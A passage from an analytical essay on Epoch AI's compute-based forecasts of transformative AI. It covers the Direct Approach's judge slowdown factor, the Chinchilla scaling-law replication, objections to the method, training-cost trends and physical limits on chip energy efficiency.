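The slowdown factor creates a problem for the premise that indistinguishability guarantees competence, which holds only if the judge would notice incompetence. A judge who misses 98% of the evidence might miss a flawed proof. An ideal judge is too strict, because it would identify the model by an unusual rate of commas even if the model's science were perfect. The right judge would catch every error that matters and ignore the rest, and a single number for how slowly people react to all kinds of evidence cannot describe that judge.

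Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant and recommended publishing it, but objected to the slowdown factor on different grounds. He thought people who knew they were reacting too slowly could correct for it, but real judges would also make errors, taking some evidence as pointing to the wrong writer. He also questioned the assumption that the judge stops right at the confidence threshold, since a model might write almost perfectly and then make one obvious mistake. Then the evidence jumps well past the threshold, and for a given KL divergence the judge needs more text on average than the formula predicts.

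Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. They would earn rewards for speed and for being right about 90% of the time, and would practice until they were good at it. Researchers would then compare their average with the ideal judge's and repeat the test on different kinds of text to see whether the factor stays constant. The ideal judge's score would still come from an estimate of the KL divergence, so any error in the scaling law would affect the measured slowdown.

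They also suggested testing the whole method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where its upper bounds could be compared with the compute that programs actually needed.

### The Chinchilla replication

Epoch later found a problem with the scaling law itself. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have access to DeepMind's data, so they downloaded a chart from the original paper and read each model's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the point's color. They then refitted the formula to 240 points, leaving out five outliers.

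The new values were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Members of DeepMind's team confirmed that their optimizer, the program that searched for the best fit, had stopped too early. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team probably had fewer than 500. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the original formula implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new formula gives about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used.

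The correction lowers the Direct Approach's estimate of the training compute for the 5,600-token paper from 2 × 10³¹ to 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Undoing the rounding alone would lower it only to about 1.2 × 10³¹ FLOP. With the correction, text ten times longer requires about 400,000 times as much compute, down from 3 million times.

| Text length (tokens) | Human judge's slowdown | FLOP, 2022 coefficients | FLOP, 2024 coefficients |
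|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 290 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5,600 | 53 | 2 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 5,600 | 10 | 1 × 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³³ |
| 5,600 | 1 (ideal judge) | 4 × 10⁴² | 8 × 10³⁸ |
| 21,000 | 53 | 1 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³² |
| 56,000 | 53 | 7 × 10³⁷ | 7 × 10³⁴ |

Under the newer coefficients, a slowdown as high as 290 is harder to reconcile with the fact that developers had already reached 10²⁵ FLOP by early 2023 without producing TAI. In May 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis ran Epoch's code with both sets of coefficients. The newer set lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, or to 10³³ with the five outliers included.

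*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that DeepMind's advice on balancing model size and data holds up well. Choosing that balance demands less of the formula than predicting the loss of a model ten orders of magnitude larger. Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the original data well but predicts the losses of larger models less accurately as their compute gets further from that data.

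### Objections to imitating text

One commenter on Barnett's announcement argued that E is only the loss that a particular architecture, trained in a particular way on particular data, would approach in the limit, and that it has no necessary connection to the entropy of language. Barnett agreed, but said E should match the entropy if the models are flexible enough. He conceded that real models might never reach that point, partly because they can process only a limited amount of text at once.

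This objection is more serious than his reply suggests, because the paper example leaves a margin of only 0.017 nats. If E is even 0.02 nats above the true entropy, no amount of compute will bring this kind of model within the margin. The standard error of E in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is 0.03.

The step from loss to k-performance also has a gap. Training loss measures how well the model predicts human text, but the judge reads text the model wrote. The evidence in that text is measured by a different KL divergence, with the two distributions swapped. The two divergences are close when the distributions nearly match, but a model can predict human writing well and still occasionally produce something no human would write.

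Another objection is that internet text differs from scientific writing. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia, and *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) notes that a scaling law applies only to the distribution of text used in training. Barnett answered that the exponents look similar across many kinds of data even when the other coefficients differ, and that one could correct for the bias by, for example, adding two orders of magnitude to the estimate. But similar exponents may not be enough. The replication changed the exponents α by less than 0.01 and β by less than 0.09, and these changes, together with the other corrections, moved the estimate by two orders of magnitude.

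Several readers doubted that writing papers is a good stand-in for doing research. Science requires experiments, and a model cannot learn the result of a new experiment from existing text. A short equation can also take a lot of thought, so a paper's length may understate how long the model must reason. Barnett accepted that research involves more than thinking. He said he was estimating when models could reason reliably over long stretches, and that he too found it questionable to assume TAI would follow.

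The derivation also assumes that language is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means its statistics stay the same over time and a long enough sample reveals all of them. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged that real language is neither. Sempere wondered whether the assumption fails for texts with new discoveries, which matter most here. A commenter added that events outside the text affect what people write next, and thought that ignoring them makes TAI look closer than it is.

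Data could also be a limit. With the original coefficients, the 5,600-token example requires about 4 × 10¹⁶ training tokens, about 30,000 times as many as Chinchilla used. The 2024 coefficients reduce the requirement to about 6 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

In the 2023 Epoch AI essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett argued that compute would usually limit AI more than data would, because the optimal amount of training data grows only with about the square root of compute. Developers could also generate synthetic text or train on images and video. He thought a shortage of high-quality data for particular tasks was a more likely bottleneck.

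### Compute, loss and benchmark scores

The same essay presents the Direct Approach as part of a larger argument that compute drives AI progress and that its effects are fairly predictable. Barnett's personal estimate of the training compute required with 2023 algorithms was centered near 10³² FLOP, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

He also used compute to argue against TAI within four years. He estimated from Nvidia's revenue that all the AI chips in the world could perform at most about 10²² FLOP per second. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, those chips could run only about 10 million human-equivalent workers even with perfect software, compared with a human workforce of about 3 billion.

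For evidence of predictability, Barnett relied on a 2023 study by his colleague David Owen, *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* Earlier research had mostly tried to explain test scores with model size alone. Owen used the loss that scaling laws predict from size and data, and found that it adequately explained performance on most of the tasks he examined. Average scores on two broad collections of tests, BIG-bench and MMLU, rose smoothly with scale.

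Later work suggests that the link between loss and ability is weaker for individual tasks. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, found that as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and worsens on still others, even as overall loss falls smoothly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, predicted benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget. This extrapolated better than predicting the loss and then converting it into accuracy, because errors compound over the two steps.

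The Direct Approach faces a similar risk because it depends on the loss. But it cannot simply adopt Krajewski and colleagues' solution, because their method needs scores from smaller models, and no model has yet been scored on a test of being transformative. An average over many economically useful tasks might come closest to such a test, and Owen found the smoothest trends in averages.

### Reinforcement learning and METR's time horizons

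In 2023 it was reasonable to think of language models mainly as imitators of text. Since OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, developers have also relied on reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Correct answers are rewarded whether or not a person would have written them that way, so a model can become more competent while becoming easier to distinguish from a human.

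This is consistent with the premise, which doesn't require capable models to resemble people, but it makes the upper bound less informative. Reasoning models also do better when they can use more compute to think after training. Even before o1, Epoch AI had estimated that using 10 to 1,000 times more compute to run a model could improve it as much as training it with 10 to 100 times more compute. A requirement stated only in training compute doesn't account for these gains.

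METR measures more directly how long a task AI can handle. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. In November 2026 METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

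K-performance should grow much more slowly. With the 2024 coefficients, doubling it takes about 49 times as much effective compute. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth in Epoch's data, that would take about 20 months, or about 23 with the original coefficients. The comparison suggests that, at least in software, models are learning to complete long tasks much sooner than they could learn to imitate people over long texts. It does not show that the scaling law is wrong, because the two measures use different units and METR's tasks are easy to score.

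The evidence from messier work is weaker. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Kelly Hong tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work in November 2026. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

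## From training trends to a forecast date, and the energy limits of chips

To turn a training requirement into a date, a forecaster also has to project spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. Epoch had been collecting data on all three. In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Ben Cottier estimated the computing cost of training 124 notable systems from 2009 to 2022. Developers rarely disclose this cost, so he divided each system's training compute by the number of FLOP a dollar bought at the time. He assumed developers replace their chips after two years and get 35% of the chips' theoretical speed. The estimates cover only the hardware for the final training run, not electricity, staff or earlier experiments.

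Across all the systems, training costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about threefold. Among 25 unusually large systems published since late 2015, they grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58%. The slower rate is partly due to two expensive Go programs early in that period, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which make later systems look less extreme. Cottier noted that the two rates could not stay this different for long, because ordinary systems would come to cost more than the largest ones. At the faster rate, the cost of the largest run would pass $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP, in 2032. His best guess, which used the slower rate and started from $380 million in 2025, was that the largest run would reach that cost in 2040.

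In April 2023, Epoch collected its figures on compute, data, hardware, algorithms and costs in a public dashboard, *Machine Learning Trends* (2023). The dashboard put the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, at $40 million. A reader of Epoch's announcement objected that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said GPT-4 cost over $100 million. Fortune (2024) called Altman's figure vague, and that figure may include more than the final training run.

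Better disclosure would settle such questions. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 appeal in *Communications of the ACM*, pointed out that no award-winning paper at three major AI conferences in 2021 had clearly stated its training compute. It estimated that training GPT-4 took up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's list of the largest models later gave a figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch's database of AI models grew to over 800 systems during 2023 and now has more than 3,700. Even entries labeled "confident" could be off by a factor of three, and "speculative" ones by a factor of 30. The largest training run that Epoch listed in September 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a higher New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

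### The interactive model

In May 2023, Epoch published an interactive model that combined these trends with the Direct Approach. Like bio anchors, it multiplies spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic progress to get the effective compute of the largest training run each year. It repeats the calculation many times with random inputs. In each repetition, TAI arrives in the first year when effective compute exceeds the training requirement. The probability of TAI by 2050, for example, is the share of repetitions in which TAI arrives by then.

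In the model, spending starts at $61 million in 2023, which Epoch AI based on its tentative estimate for GPT-4. It grows quickly until it approaches a limit, defined as a share of world output. The 80% interval for that share runs from 0.0137% to 1.46%. The middle of the range is about 0.14%, or $165 billion at 2023 output. Once spending reaches the limit, it can grow only as fast as the world economy.

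For chips, the model starts from a December 2022 projection by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of how fast the best graphics processors (GPUs) would become. It adds gains of up to a factor of 250 from designing chips for AI. It also assumes that developers keep chips longer when progress slows, from three years if chips improve by 30% a year to twelve if they stop improving. A dollar therefore buys more computing over a chip's lifetime even after chips stop getting faster. In 2023 a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so $61 million buys about 2.4 × 10²⁵, close to the later estimate for GPT-4.

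For algorithms, the model uses the rate of progress in computer vision, about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch's staff supplied a multiplier for how much faster or slower language models might improve, and a limit on the total gain.

An early version of the model gave a median date of 2036 and a 70% chance of TAI by 2050. The version now on Epoch's website gives a median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch made several changes in between:

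- On July 31, 2023, it lowered the training requirements and replaced a staff estimate of algorithmic progress, 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, with a slower range from the vision data, 0.21 to 0.65.
- On August 23, it fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a small share of repetitions.
- On October 20, it raised algorithmic progress to between 0.24 and 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, and spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246%.

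The October change to spending in effect replaces Cottier's trend for the largest systems with his trend for all systems. Spending takes about 17 years to grow from $61 million to $165 billion at the first trend's rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, but only seven at the second's rate of 0.49. Much of the growth in compute therefore comes before about 2030, and progress after that depends mainly on chips and algorithms. This helps explain why the probability reaches 57% by 2030 but only 91% by 2100.

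The published specification is not fully reliable for reproducing the forecast. Its appendix still has the older values for spending growth and algorithmic progress. The main text also gives the scaling-law coefficient A as 306, while Hoffmann and colleagues reported 406.4. If the simulation used 306, its compute requirements would be about 2.3 times too low, a small error compared with their spread over many orders of magnitude.

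Epoch warned that the results illustrate what follows if past trends continue, and are not its authors' overall view of when TAI will arrive. Unlike the Full Takeoff Model, this model does not account for AI speeding up its own development.

### The forecasters who rejected the result

The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar ran the model with predictions about spending and algorithms from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, keeping Epoch's other inputs. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, and 89 experts spent four months making and debating predictions. It closed on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

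| | Epoch, early version | Epoch, current version | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inputs* | | | | |
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.24–0.78 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest run | $60 million | $61 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 146–246% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| *Results* | | | | |
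| Median year of TAI | 2036 | 2029 | 2065 | 2052 |
| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 85% | 38% | 49% |
| TAI by 2070 | 76% | not given | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' own estimate for 2070 | | | 3.75% | 16% |

The forecasters' inputs delay the model's predicted arrival of TAI by decades, mostly because they expected spending to grow slowly. Even with those inputs, the model gives TAI a far higher probability than the forecasters did. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of TAI by 2070 at 3.75%, and the median expert put it at 16%.

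Disagreement about spending and algorithms therefore explains only part of the difference. Replacing Epoch's inputs with the superforecasters' lowers the chance of TAI by 2070 from 76% to 53%, and something else must explain the drop from 53% to 3.75%. The superforecasters may have thought that TAI needs far more compute than the Direct Approach implies, or that compute alone would not be enough.

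The definitions also differ. The survey counted AI as transformative only if world output in some year rose more than 15% above its previous peak. The model requires only that developers can afford a large enough training run. Someone could expect such a run by 2070 and still doubt that the economy would grow that fast, for example because of regulation or slow adoption. The gap also doesn't show which side is right, since people's answers to separate questions may be inconsistent.

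The superforecasters underestimated spending on training. They forecast that the largest run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, but by Epoch's estimate GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Some tournament teams had argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, or that a shortage of text would keep models small.

### Spending and compute since 2023

Epoch's spending projections can now be checked too. Starting from $61 million in 2023, the original growth range implies that the largest training run of 2026 would cost between about $150 million and $430 million, while the October 2023 range implies between $900 million and $2.5 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch's database had grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 by July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. That is much closer to the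 original range than to the October 2023 one. Cottier's best guess of $380 million for 2025 also looks accurate.

Other forecasts were too high. Fortune reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in August 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024, and perhaps a $10 billion model by 2025. In June 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard still projected that the largest models would cost over $1 billion by 2027. These comparisons are rough because the database has cost estimates for only some models and developers may define training costs more broadly.

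Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Combining this with the midpoint of each spending range gives about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2026 under the original assumptions and 2 × 10²⁷ under the revised ones. The training compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, 5 × 10²⁶ and nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, fall between these two projections.

Growth was also uneven. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 22 times as much as GPT-4 had taken less than two years earlier. That matches the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch reports for leading language models since 2020. But GPT-6 Astra came more than a year and a half after Grok-3, and its estimate is only about twice as large.

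Companies kept spending on compute but put more of the money into uses other than the initial training run, such as experiments, further training, and serving customers. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

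Anthropic has also said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including the later stages of training. backslashN (2026) pointed out this statement in *backslashN's Shortform*, and another commenter replied that the company's largest models could still have used more. If models that advanced the state of the art needed less compute than Grok-3, the size of the largest training run is a worse guide to progress than it was in 2023.

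The record also gives a rough check on the training requirement. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency each year since GPT-4, as Epoch's later data suggest, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026 is equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with early-2023 algorithms. TAI has not arrived, so training requirements below that level now look less likely.

### How far chips can improve

Every forecast of this kind assumes that chips will keep improving for years. In early 2023, Epoch planned a study of the physical limits to that improvement, which it published in December. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how many operations a chip could ever perform per joule of energy. The energy efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all modern processors, has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000.

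A chip loses energy in three main ways, one of which is switching its transistors on and off. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A transistor must use perhaps 10 to 100 times more to store a bit reliably, and Ho and colleagues chose a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. They estimated that one 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches. The low figure comes from a bare multiplier circuit of about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. The high figure allows for the control circuits of a real chip.

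Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy:

energy per operation = capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

Wires have become a larger part of the total as transistors have shrunk, because a wire's capacitance per meter hardly changes with its size. Shorter wires and lower voltages would save energy, but circuits become unreliable if the voltage is too low. The paper considers 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

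The third loss is leakage, the current that escapes even when a transistor is idle. Newer transistor designs have cut it so far that Ho and colleagues left it out of the final calculation.

With every input in the middle of its range, switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which would allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The full simulation gives a lower central estimate, 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because whichever loss is larger makes up most of the total. For 16-bit operations, the paper assumes that energy use rises with the square of the number of bits, which lowers the limit sixteenfold to 2.9 × 10¹⁴. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performed about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, leaving room for a 200-fold improvement. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 50- to 1,000-fold. At the recent pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

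Nvidia's specifications imply that the B200, one of its main AI chips in 2025, performs about 2.3 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a gain of about 130-fold. At 4 bits it performs about 9 × 10¹² operations per joule, which leaves room for a gain of more than 500-fold. The possible gain is larger at 4 bits because moving from 16 bits to 4 makes the B200 only about four times as efficient, while the paper assumes it would make an ideal chip sixteen times as efficient.

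These limits are too distant to stop training runs from growing in the near future. A one-gigawatt data center running for a year at the estimated limit could perform about 9 × 10³⁰ 16-bit FLOP, roughly 9,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. With as much energy as the world consumed in 2021, chips at that limit could perform about 10³⁵ FLOP. Many training requirements in the 2023 forecasts exceed that, including Davidson's 10³⁶, so chips alone could not meet them. But those requirements are in effective compute, so better algorithms can make up the difference.

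The limit also sets a minimum price for computing. Electricity is a small part of the cost today. Running an H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, while the chip sold for about $30,000. Even if chips kept getting cheaper, a dollar could eventually buy at most about 10²² FLOP if electricity stayed at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is still about 26,000 times the amount the interactive model assumed for 2023.

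None of this applies to reversible computing, which would recover much of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. Ho and colleagues left it out because it would require redesigning chips substantially.
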